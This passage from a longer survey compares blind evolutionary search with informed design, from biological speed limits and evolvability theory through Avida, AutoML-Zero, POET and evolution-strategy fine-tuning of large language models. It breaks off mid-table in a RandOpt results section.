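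Epistasis can slow evolution down, but Wilke cites simulations he helped run in which some kinds of epistasis sped it up. A harmful mutation can persist until a second mutation makes it beneficial.

### How quickly can selection add information?

Another way to bound the speed of blind search is to count how much useful information selection adds to a genome. The physicist David MacKay did this in 1999 with a simple model. Each genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

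If genomes of G bits start out random, the average individual has G/2 good bits, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The better half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 0.4 × √G good bits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) uses 10^8 bits as a rough size for the human genome. At that size, the standard deviation is 5,000 bits and the gain is about 4,000 bits per generation.

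Sex allows the gains to continue because the survivors have good bits in different places, and their children inherit new combinations of them. This restores the variation that selection needs. Without sex, children are close copies of one parent. The best lineage soon takes over, mutation is the only source of new differences, and the gain falls to about one bit per generation. By MacKay's formula, a large sexual population would replace all 50 million bad bits in about 25,000 generations. An asexual population would take roughly 50 million generations.

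Robert Worden had published a much lower limit in 1995, and he claims that it holds with or without sex. He measures information by how much selection narrows the variety of visible traits. For example, a population that goes from half blue eyes and half brown to all blue has gained one bit. If each pair has N offspring on average, Worden's limit is

log₂(N/2) bits per generation,

which is one bit for four children. This has to cover every trait at once, from immunity to intelligence.

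Worden objects to MacKay's assumption that good bits simply add up. Swapping letters in a gene does not improve a protein by equal steps, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. The point about products is weaker than Worden thinks, because MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and multiplying many small advantages gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. The model does break down under epistasis, when a single fault is fatal or when the same bit is good in one genome and bad in another.

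The speed of evolution in Worden's own example also depends on epistasis. He imagines a new ability that takes 40 bits, raises fitness by 20%, and evolves in ten stages, each adding 4 bits and 2% fitness. One individual in 16 has the right 4 bits for a given stage by chance, and with a 2% advantage that group takes about 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. But this assumes that each stage can start only after the previous one finishes. If the ten improvements were independent, a sexual population could spread them all at once and finish roughly ten times sooner.

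The two limits apply to different kinds of trait. MacKay's limit is plausible for a trait like height, which depends on many genes with small, nearly separate effects, but looks far too fast for a new organ with interlocking parts. Mixing genomes can also separate genes that work well together. Otto and Lenormand (2002) report that in theoretical models, selection often favours high rates of recombination only under quite restrictive conditions.

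In the blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that selection can maintain at most 10^8 meaningful DNA bases in mammals. That is 25 megabytes, a thirtieth of the genome's full capacity. Copying errors affect about one base in 10^8 per generation. He reasoned that each harmful mutation eventually takes one death to remove, and that mammals have only about one bit of selection per generation for removing them.

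Yudkowsky later warned that his simulation had not confirmed this. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Taken literally, that would allow 10^16 bases, far more than the human genome contains. The error in the original argument is probably the assumption that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. With sexual reproduction, some children inherit many more harmful mutations than others, so a single death can remove many at once. Yudkowsky now advises against citing the 25-megabyte figure, though he still thinks a gain of around one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution.

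The last two million years contain about 80,000 human generations. If Worden's limit is right, selection could have added at most one bit per generation, or 10 kilobytes in total, to the brain's design in that time. Worden concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates and mostly have more of the same circuits. I wouldn't rest that conclusion on a disputed limit, but neuron counts also support it.

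### What can evolve from scores alone?

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treats evolution as a form of learning and asks what it can learn. In this model, a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions, such as a rule for when a cell should make a certain protein. Every combination of conditions has an ideal response, and an organism's performance is how closely its responses match the ideal ones on average. In each generation, the process tries a limited number of mutants and estimates each one's performance from a limited number of experiences. It then keeps a mutant that does better than its parent or, if there is none, one that does about as well.

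Valiant calls a class of rules *evolvable* if this process gets close to every rule in the class in polynomial time, using polynomially many mutants and experiences. Rules of the form "respond only if conditions A, C and F all hold" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common.

In 2008, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted form of *statistical query* learning. In the ordinary form, the learner never sees individual examples and can only ask for estimates of averages over them. In the restricted form, it can only ask how closely a candidate rule correlates with the correct answers, which is also how mutants are scored during selection. Feldman's *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) analyses the ordinary form further.

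This restriction prevents evolution from learning some simple rules. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a lamp lights when an odd number of certain hidden switches are on. There are 2^100 possible hidden sets. Over random settings, every wrong guess at the set predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even a guess that is wrong about only one switch. As in the all-or-nothing version of the 100-bit puzzle, the scores don't show which wrong guesses are closer, so evolution cannot find the hidden set in polynomial time. But someone who can see individual settings and whether the lamp lit can treat each one as an equation and solve for the set after slightly more than 100 examples.

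Learning hidden parity rules is probably the clearest theoretical case of a problem that selection cannot solve and an informed method can. It is weaker evidence in favor of neural networks than it seems, because gradient descent also learns mostly from averages over many examples and has similar trouble with these rules.

The limit applies to what selection can encode directly in a genome. It does not prevent selection from producing a brain that can solve the problem by applying algebra to the examples. People can solve the switch puzzle although none of their ancestors were rewarded for solving it. For general intelligence, the question is therefore whether a good learner is evolvable, which is not yet known from Valiant's theory for anything as complicated as a brain.

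### Why more dials mean more tests

A neural network can have billions of weights. A blind method can nudge them all at random and see whether the score improves, without calculating the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error falls fastest. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017) that, for smooth, bowl-shaped functions of n variables, such methods need at most on the order of n times as many steps as gradient descent.

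The factor n arises because a random direction in high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any particular one. With a million weights, the typical overlap between a random direction and the gradient is one part in a thousand. The improvement from the best step along a direction scales with the square of this overlap, so a random direction gives about a millionth of the improvement that the gradient would.

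Averaging the results of many random nudges to a neural network's weights gives a better estimate of the gradient. Many computers can test the nudges at the same time, but this doesn't reduce the total work. Calculating the exact gradient takes only a few times as much computation as one test, but it requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights and known formulas that connect the two. If the score comes from a physical robot or a program that either runs or crashes, nudging may be the only choice.

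The factor of n is a worst case. It applies when the landscape curves about equally in every direction, so that random movement in any of them does damage. In many problems the score is sensitive to only a few directions, and random movement in the others does almost no harm. The slowdown then depends on the *effective dimension*, which is roughly the total curvature over all directions divided by the largest curvature in any single direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and a million others each have a curvature of 0.00001. The total is 11, so the slowdown is around 11 instead of a million.

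A low effective dimension makes blind search of large networks possible in principle, and experiments on large pretrained models give some idea of when the effective dimension is low. But the analysis covers only descent towards a nearby local minimum, so it does not help a search that is near the wrong one.

### When better scores lead the wrong way

A landscape is *deceptive* if following the score leads away from the best designs. The trapped pairs of bits were a small example. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied a more natural example in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze.

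At first they scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished. In the harder of their two mazes, several dead ends ran close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it. Robots that entered the dead ends scored well and took over the population. Only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

Lehman and Stanley then used what they call *novelty search*, which ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing far from where earlier and current robots had finished. Once the population had filled the dead ends, robots got no reward for finishing there and had to steer well enough to get somewhere else. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. The mutations were still blind, since only the selection rule had changed.

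The weakness of novelty search is that most new behaviours are useless. When Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer wall, robots could keep earning rewards by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for robots scored on distance. Novelty search works where few different behaviours are possible, or where new behaviour requires some skill.

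Deception is a serious problem for Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that selecting directly for intelligence could save computation. The wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses and its rivals would all have failed any intelligence test, so the test could not have shown which had the more promising nervous system. Their series of gradually harder tests would help only if the designer knew which simple abilities lead to general intelligence. Natural selection, which had no such series, rewarded many different ways of surviving and reproducing, and this may have preserved stepping stones that a single test would have eliminated.

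The same short-sightedness can damage the search process itself. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less does better at first, even if it later runs out of improvements. In the simulations of *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, mutation rates typically evolved to low values on rugged landscapes. Programmers had already found that letting evolutionary algorithms set their own mutation rates worked on toy problems, but that the rates generally settled at poor levels on harder ones. Self-modification by blind variation risks the same failure, because a change that makes the improver worse in the long run can still score best on every immediate test.

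### Chaitin's comparison of chance and design

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared blind and deliberate search in *Proving Darwin* (2012). The organism in his model is a computer program that calculates a single whole number and then stops, and that number is its fitness. The goal is to reach the largest number that any program of up to N bits can produce. The task always remains difficult, because naming ever larger numbers with short programs takes unlimited mathematical creativity.

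A mutation is also a program. It takes the current organism as input and produces a new one, which replaces the old if it calculates a larger number. Random mutations are more likely to be short programs than long ones. Chaitin considers three ways of searching:

| Method | Steps to reach the goal | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which tries every program | About 2^N | 10^301 |
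| Cumulative evolution by random mutation | Between N^2 and N^3 | A million to a billion |
| "Intelligent design", which picks the best mutation each time | About N | 1,000 |

The proof uses a number called Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Its first N binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to N bits stop, and so to find the largest number those programs can produce. An organism can store an underestimate of Ω, and mutation number k adds 2^−k to it. If the new estimate is still too low, the organism calculates a larger number and survives. If it is too high, the organism runs forever and is discarded.

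Chaitin's designer applies mutations 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, which settles one digit at each step. When mutations are random, each digit is settled only once the right mutation comes up. Writing down the number k takes about log₂ k bits, so mutation k has a probability of slightly less than 1/k, and the average wait for it is slightly more than k steps. The waits for N digits add up to a little more than N^2. As in the 100-bit puzzle, most of the saving over exhaustive search comes from keeping partial successes, and choosing the mutations by design gives a further, much smaller saving.

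The comparison leaves out most of what makes real evolution and engineering difficult. There is only one organism at a time, with no population, no sex and no changing environment. Each program counts as one step, however long it runs. Chaitin also needs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can do this for all programs, so no machine could carry out Chaitin's evolution exactly as described. Every rejected mutation also gives the search information from the oracle that no real test could supply. Chaitin's designer is also given the best mutation at every step, and the model does not count the work of finding it.

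## What has blind search built in computers from scratch?

Chaitin's evolving programs are theoretical, but researchers have been evolving real ones since the 1950s. Blind search has since designed electronic circuits, made simulated creatures walk and rediscovered some basic methods of machine learning, but it has built nothing close to general intelligence. In nearly every success, people supplied the building blocks and a score that rewarded partial progress.

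### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a human in conversation would need at most about 10^9 binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it.

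The first child machine would probably be a poor one, so the experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this with evolution, matching the machine's structure to the hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster, because survival is a slow way to measure advantages and someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. So Turing was mostly proposing informed variation, though he thought a learning machine should probably include a random element too.

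He also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment: the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted the teacher to also be able to give the machine instructions in a language. An evolutionary algorithm normally receives only scores.

### Friedberg's program does worse than chance

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried to get a computer to write programs from success and failure alone. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a simple computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" that checked Herman's answers and a "learner" that changed its 64-instruction program. The tasks were tiny, such as computing the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The learner changed instructions at random and favoured those that had appeared in successful programs.

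According to *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), Herman made several hundred thousand errors on a task before its first success. A task made up of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computer time. This assumes that the search gets no credit for solving half the task, as in the all-or-nothing version of the 100-bit puzzle.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in 1961 that the method took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. He blamed two problems. First, changing one instruction usually makes either no difference to a program's performance or a very large one. The fitness landscape is therefore mostly flat, and a search that takes small steps has nothing to guide it. Second, a program depends on groups of instructions working together, so rewarding instructions one at a time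 gives credit to the wrong things.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the method in *A Learning Machine* and compared it with versions that did not score instructions. They thought the scoring helped. Minsky disagreed, because even the improved machine was slightly worse than chance, and he thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random. He was more impressed by a later experiment in the same work, which split a problem into parts and solved them in order.

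Minsky concluded that a learning system can handle very hard problems only if it can build on earlier results and starts with a graded series of easier problems. Otherwise, he thought, the machine would need advanced abilities at the outset or a search on the scale of organic evolution. Friedberg thought he was still far from his ultimate goals. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reports his remark that he was as close to them as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

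### Populations and recombination

Later researchers changed what they varied and how, which produced four families of evolutionary algorithm. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, dates the first three to 1964, 1964–65 and 1975. Koza's main book on the fourth appeared in 1992.

| Family | Main originators | What evolves | Main source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | Lawrence Fogel | Simple machines with a fixed set of internal states | Random changes to states and rules |
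| Evolution strategies | Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel | Lists of numbers, such as the dimensions of a part | Small random amounts added to each number |
| Genetic algorithms | John Holland | Strings of bits | Recombination of two parents, with rare mutations |
| Genetic programming | John Koza | Computer programs | Recombination and mutation of program parts |

Fogel set out to create artificial intelligence. He reasoned that intelligence requires prediction, so his machines read a sequence of symbols and had to predict the next one. A mutation could change an output or a rule, add or delete a state, or change the starting state. Most scientists ignored the field for almost three decades, largely because computers were too slow (Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel, 1997, *Evolutionary Computation*). When it grew, engineers mostly used it to optimise designs.

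Researchers in genetic programming took up Friedberg's goal of getting computers to write programs, but used populations and recombination. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 successes by Koza's group and others. They include an electrical filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917, which genetic programming rediscovered, and a network that sorts seven items in 16 steps. In a 1998 robot football competition, one evolved program finished in the middle of the rankings against 34 human-written programs.

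These results show that blind variation can produce designs that engineers would respect. But "human-competitive" is a generous label, because a result qualifies if it matches an old patent. The list also omits failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. Many of the searches began with components that engineers in the field already used, and each had a score written for one problem, so a program that evolved to design filters could not also play football.

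Other researchers evolved bodies as well as programs. In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simple simulated robots made of bars, motors and artificial neurons, scoring each by how far it moved. They then built some of the best on a 3D printer. The machines could crawl, although some covered much less ground than in simulation.

### Evolving a complex function in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much a search depends on rewards for simpler abilities. It used Avida, a software world of "digital organisms", small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time.

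Each population began with 3,600 copies of one ancestor, which had 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Mutations could replace any instruction with another of the 26 available, or insert or delete one. Each time the ancestor copied itself, an average of 0.225 mutations occurred. Each new organism killed its parent or a neighbour and took its place. Each run lasted long enough for nearly 16,000 generations of the ancestor.

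An organism could earn extra processing time by performing logic functions on pairs of 32-bit strings. The hardest, called EQU for "equals", outputs a 1 wherever the two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one available instruction performs any logic, and EQU needs at least five uses of it. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions. An organism got no reward for EQU if even one of the 32 output bits was wrong.

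In the main experiment, the environment also rewarded eight simpler functions. Performing either of the easiest two doubled an organism's processing speed, performing EQU multiplied it by 32, and the other rewards fell in between. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions ran about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

| What the environment rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
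|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the first row, so too few trials can't explain their failure. The first-row populations evolved EQU about once per 27 million genomes tested, while the last-row populations tested more than a billion between them without success. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length, so neither group could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

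The simpler functions helped because organisms reused the code that performed them. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU after 110 earlier changes along that line of descent. During those changes, selection preserved useful pieces because they already brought rewards, not because EQU would later need them.

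No single stepping stone was essential. The parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each function was missing from at least one of these parents. EQU also evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that withheld one or two of the simpler rewards. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve a complex ability without knowing the exact route to it. But Lenski and colleagues did not report what happens when, say, four or five of the eight rewards are missing, so the experiment does not show how few stepping stones are enough.

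In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it. Lenski and colleagues traced one of these populations, in which the harmful mutation destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. Reversing the harmful mutation made EQU disappear.

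An obvious objection is that the experimenters made the outcome too easy by rewarding exactly the functions that lead to EQU. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their experiment confirmed this. That is a good answer for biologists who want to know whether complex features can evolve, but it is less helpful for evolving general intelligence, because nobody has a comparable list of steps that lead to it.

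### Evolving a way to learn

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used blind variation to search for learning algorithms rather than programs with fixed skills. If an evolved program can learn, each skill does not have to evolve separately, just as humans can learn to read without having evolved to do so.

Each candidate was a program with three parts. One set up its memory, one made predictions, and one updated the memory once given the right answer. All three started empty. Mutations inserted or deleted instructions, changed what an instruction acted on, or replaced a whole part with random instructions. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, such as adding numbers, multiplying matrices and taking a sine. None of these operations calculated a gradient. The search chose a parent by drawing a few programs at random and taking the best. It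 then mutated a copy of the parent and discarded the oldest program in the population.

Good algorithms were extremely rare, in some cases about one in 10^12 candidates even for simple tasks. Evolution outperformed random sampling, and its advantage grew as good algorithms became rarer. Real and colleagues made the search practical by using very small learning tasks, on which one processor core could test up to about 10,000 candidates a second. At that speed, one core would take about three years to test 10^12 candidates. They spread the work over many machines and skipped candidates that behaved like ones they had already tested.

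On artificial problems, the search rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. The mutations contained no information about gradients, but programs that calculated gradients learned better and so survived. On the harder task of telling apart two kinds of object in shrunken photographs, the best evolved algorithm was about 84% accurate, compared with 82% for a simple hand-designed neural network. The evolved algorithm had acquired several techniques researchers already used, including adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. When training data were scarce, similar searches tended to evolve ways of adding noise that stop a program from memorising its examples.

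AutoML-Zero is the best evidence that blind search can invent a learning algorithm, and it weakens Byrnes's claim that people would have to write one. It does not answer his objection about the computation needed to run a full course of learning for every candidate, because its learning tasks were tiny. The algorithms it found were also decades behind the best human designs, and the search was not entirely from scratch, since it was given matrix operations, a three-part template and labelled examples.

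A related Google project produced something more useful by starting its search closer to the goal. In 2023 it evolved Lion, a rule for updating a neural network's weights during training, from copies of a standard human-designed rule. Starting from these copies resembles the regeneration process of Chatterjee and colleagues, and it means that people had already done most of the search.

### Why artificial evolution runs out of novelty

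Most evolutionary runs improve quickly and then stall. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues traced, organisms performed all nine rewarded functions from the 306th of 344 changes onwards. They could still evolve to copy themselves more efficiently, but the experiment rewarded no other functions. Starting with a harder test does not solve this, because selection cannot favor any variant if they all score zero. Selecting on a single score can also eliminate variants that would have led to better ones, a problem novelty search tries to avoid.

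In nature, organisms keep changing what other organisms need to do to survive. Trees created opportunities for climbing animals, and faster prey created pressure for faster predators. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray saw something similar in Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs. Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code, and then hosts evolved that resisted them. But Tierra was a simple world where success mostly meant copying faster, and its programs never took on anything like a new kind of problem. Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and increasingly complex things without an obvious limit. No artificial system has matched life on Earth in this respect.

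In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley proposed a remedy called POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. POET evolves the problems along with the solutions. Its agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation, and its problems are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The process has four parts:

1. It begins with one walker on flat ground.
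2. It mutates existing courses at random, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, with a preference for courses unlike earlier ones.
3. It improves each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy, which nudges the walker's weights at random and moves them towards the nudges that scored well.
4. It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if a visitor does better.

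POET produced walkers that could cross courses on which the same evolution strategy failed when it started from scratch. Training on a direct sequence of gradually harder versions of those courses also failed to match POET. Much of the difference comes from transfers, in which POET moves a walker from one course to another. One walker got stuck shuffling on one knee because that worked well enough on flat ground. Its descendants learned to stand up after they moved to a course with stumps, which no designer had planned as a stepping stone. When one of them returned to the flat course, it walked faster than the original.

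POET's weakness was that it described every course with a few numbers, so the possible challenges were all variations on crossing uneven ground. A 2020 version generated more varied terrain and kept producing new courses for longer, but its agents still only walked.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, treated POET as the first step in a much larger programme. An "AI-generating algorithm" would start simple and produce general AI by itself. It would search for network designs, learning algorithms and environments to learn in. Clune considered the search for environments the hardest and least studied of the three. The programme does not require blind variation, since gradient descent could do much of the learning inside it.

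Clune contrasts this with the "manual approach", in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and then combine them. He lists nearly sixty possible components and notes that they interact, so a version that works well with some may fail with others. Existing projects had combined only around six to thirteen, and he thought combining them all might take an effort like the Apollo programme. He also cites past cases in which learned designs replaced handmade ones, such as image recognition, where systems that learned their own features replaced those using hand-designed features after 2012. He expected the same to happen in machine learning itself, and thought it more likely than not that AI-generating algorithms would reach general AI first.

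Clune's other main argument is that this is the only approach we know works, because evolution has already produced general intelligence. That shows the process can succeed, but not that it usually does, since intelligent observers will always find that it succeeded in their own case (an observation selection effect). Clune concedes that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he leaves open how to reduce that to a practical amount.

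Events since 2019 have supported only part of Clune's forecast. Learning has replaced much of the hand design, and one trained language model now does work that once required many separate programs. But engineers designed the model's basic architecture, the Transformer, by hand. It combines attention, skip connections and layer normalisation, all of which are on Clune's list of components. Developers also used the huge supply of text that people had already written as a substitute for generated environments.

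Clune's programme continues, but its search is no longer blind. In OMNI-EPIC (2024), he and his colleagues used language models to write the code for new environments and judge which tasks would be interesting. This widens POET's narrow range of environments, because a language model can propose kitchens and ball games as well as rougher ground. But the language model draws on human knowledge, which natural selection never had. Their later work on programs that rewrite their own code also uses a language model to propose the changes.

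As of 2026, no purely blind search has come close to general ability. This is weak evidence about what a much larger search could do, because the experiments have been tiny compared with evolution. The organisms in one Avida run executed about 10^10 instructions in total, whereas Cotra estimates that animal evolution took 10^41 operations. However, a larger computer would not supply the missing intermediate steps. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they had more trials than the successful ones.

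## Can random changes to its weights improve a large neural network?

The searches in Avida and AutoML-Zero started with almost no abilities, and reaching the first useful ones took much of the effort. A search can instead start from a pretrained model, a network that gradient descent has trained on a huge amount of text. Several groups have improved such models, some with billions of weights, by changing the weights at random and using only the models' scores to decide which changes to keep. The results are surprisingly good, but it is unclear how much of the improved ability the models already had.

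### How evolution strategies work

Most of this research uses evolution strategies, the method that trained POET's walkers. Call the network's current weights θ. The method draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number per weight. It multiplies each list by a small number σ, adds the result to θ and tests the altered network. If network i scores F_i, the new weights are

θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N) / (Nσ),

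where α controls the size of the step. The method doesn't pick a winner. It moves the weights towards all the perturbations at once, in proportion to their scores.

Suppose a network has two weights, currently 1 and 2, and its score is 10 − (first weight − 3)² − (second weight − 1)². Its current score is 5. The best weights are 3 and 1, but the search method has access only to scores. In this example, σ is 0.1, and each random number is +1 or −1 to keep the arithmetic short. Real versions draw these numbers from a bell curve.

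| Random numbers | Weights tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.1, 2.1 | 5.18 |
| +1, −1 | 1.1, 1.9 | 5.58 |
| −1, +1 | 0.9, 2.1 | 4.38 |
| −1, −1 | 0.9, 1.9 | 4.78 |

For the first weight, the weighted sum is 5.18 + 5.58 − 4.38 − 4.78 = 1.6, and dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives 4. For the second weight, the same calculation gives −2. With α = 0.1, the weights move to 1.4 and 1.8, and the score rises to 6.8.

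The numbers 4 and −2 are exactly the gradient at the starting point, because the four perturbations cover every combination of signs. A random sample would give the gradient plus noise. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, under fairly mild conditions, the average update approaches the gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the perturbations shrink fast enough. So although the variation is blind, the weights move much as they would under gradient descent and can get stuck in much the same places.

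Evolution strategies are easy to divide among many computers. Each computer can regenerate the others' random numbers from a short seed, so they only have to exchange scores. Tim Salimans and colleagues used this in 2017 to train networks for control tasks and showed that the method could compete with reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Their networks were small, and their largest population was 1,440.

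### Fine-tuning models with billions of weights

Large models looked like a bad fit for this method because, in the worst case, the number of trials a random search needs grows with the number of weights. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate the error in the update when the score changes linearly with the weights. For d weights and N perturbations, the average squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. An 8-billion-weight model can contain a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights. With 100 perturbations of that matrix, the typical error is about 400 times as long as the gradient.

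In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used random perturbations to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. According to Sarkar and colleagues, Qiu's team used only on the order of a hundred perturbations per update. Their method still beat GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

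Yulu Gan, who also worked on that experiment, later ran a broader comparison with Phillip Isola in *Neural Thickets* (2026). They gave every method the same amount of training computation, which allowed the evolution strategy 30 perturbations per step for 167 steps. On Countdown, the evolution strategy raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 60.3%, while GRPO left it at 10.0%. That gap probably overstates the evolution strategy's advantage, since GRPO's failure to improve the model may be due to unsuitable settings. With OLMo 3 7B, an open model that started out better at Countdown, the evolution strategy reached 71.0% and GRPO 68.5%. GRPO scored higher on a test of classifying chemical reactions, with 51.0% against 45.2%.

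An update that is nearly all noise can still improve a model if the effective dimension is low. Gan and Isola cite recent evidence that it is low during fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.

### EGGROLL's cheaper perturbations

Ordinary evolution strategies run slowly on large models because each perturbation needs a new random number for every weight, and moving those numbers through a chip's memory takes longer than the arithmetic. EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced in November 2025, builds each perturbation of a matrix from two short lists of random numbers. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, so the lists (2, −1) and (1, 3) produce a matrix with rows (2, 6) and (−1, −3). A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

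Such a matrix has *rank one*, and the sum of r of them has rank at most r. Low rank also saves arithmetic, because all the altered networks can share the multiplication by the original matrix and each adds only a small correction. For large populations of models with billions of weights, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. Thousands of these low-rank perturbations can add up to a change of much higher rank.

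With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on Countdown to 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO. The model used the RWKV design, which needs little memory for each answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a chip, compared with 64 for GRPO. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which use the more common Transformer design. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight RWKV model's score from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on the 2025 problems of HMMT, another mathematics competition. The model had to answer within 5,000 tokens (pieces of text), so some of the gain may have come from learning to finish in time.

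Kaya and Hashemi examined how much accuracy EGGROLL loses in exchange for speed. Its update rule would be exact if the perturbations were equally likely to point in every direction, but they are products of two random lists, which favour some directions over others. The resulting bias disappears if the score is a quadratic function of the weights, however large the perturbations are. On other landscapes, the leading error is proportional to σ²/r, so it shrinks with smaller perturbations or higher rank. Kaya and Hashemi also constructed a landscape from cosine waves on which the bias makes rank-one EGGROLL move the weights away from a peak, whereas rank-two EGGROLL moves them towards it.

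EGGROLL seems to do better on real networks. In small pieces of a 600-million-weight model, its average update pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 (1 means identical direction). In full training runs, rank eight brought no reliable improvement over rank one and made each step 12% to 25% slower. The size of the perturbations mattered far more than their rank, and quadrupling σ cut the average reward by at least 70%. Using rank one also adds hardly any noise, raising the average squared error by only 0.098% for a matrix of width 4,096.

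Their analysis led to a variant called LOO-ROLL. EGGROLL tests each perturbation twice, once added and once subtracted, and compares the two scores. LOO-ROLL tests each perturbation once and compares the score with the average of the rest of the population. For the same number of tests, this halves the squared error of the update. More accurate updates alone barely changed the final results, but LOO-ROLL did much better when it ran fewer tests per step and took more steps. In the same time, it brought a 14-billion-weight model to 79.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 71.2% for EGGROLL.

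### Guessing without any steps

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, uses blind variation and selection for a single generation, so no improvement can build on an earlier one. It makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It tests each copy on 200 practice questions and keeps the best 50. Those 50 models then answer each new question, and their most common answer becomes the final one.

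Researchers had long dismissed such guessing. In 2001 Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio found that random weights solved some standard test problems for neural networks, and concluded that the problems were too easy. But RandOpt did well on problems that researchers still use. The table gives Gan and Isola's results for Qwen2.5 3B, which has three billion weights. PPO is another form of reinforcement learning, and MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

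| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 79.8% | 58.6% |
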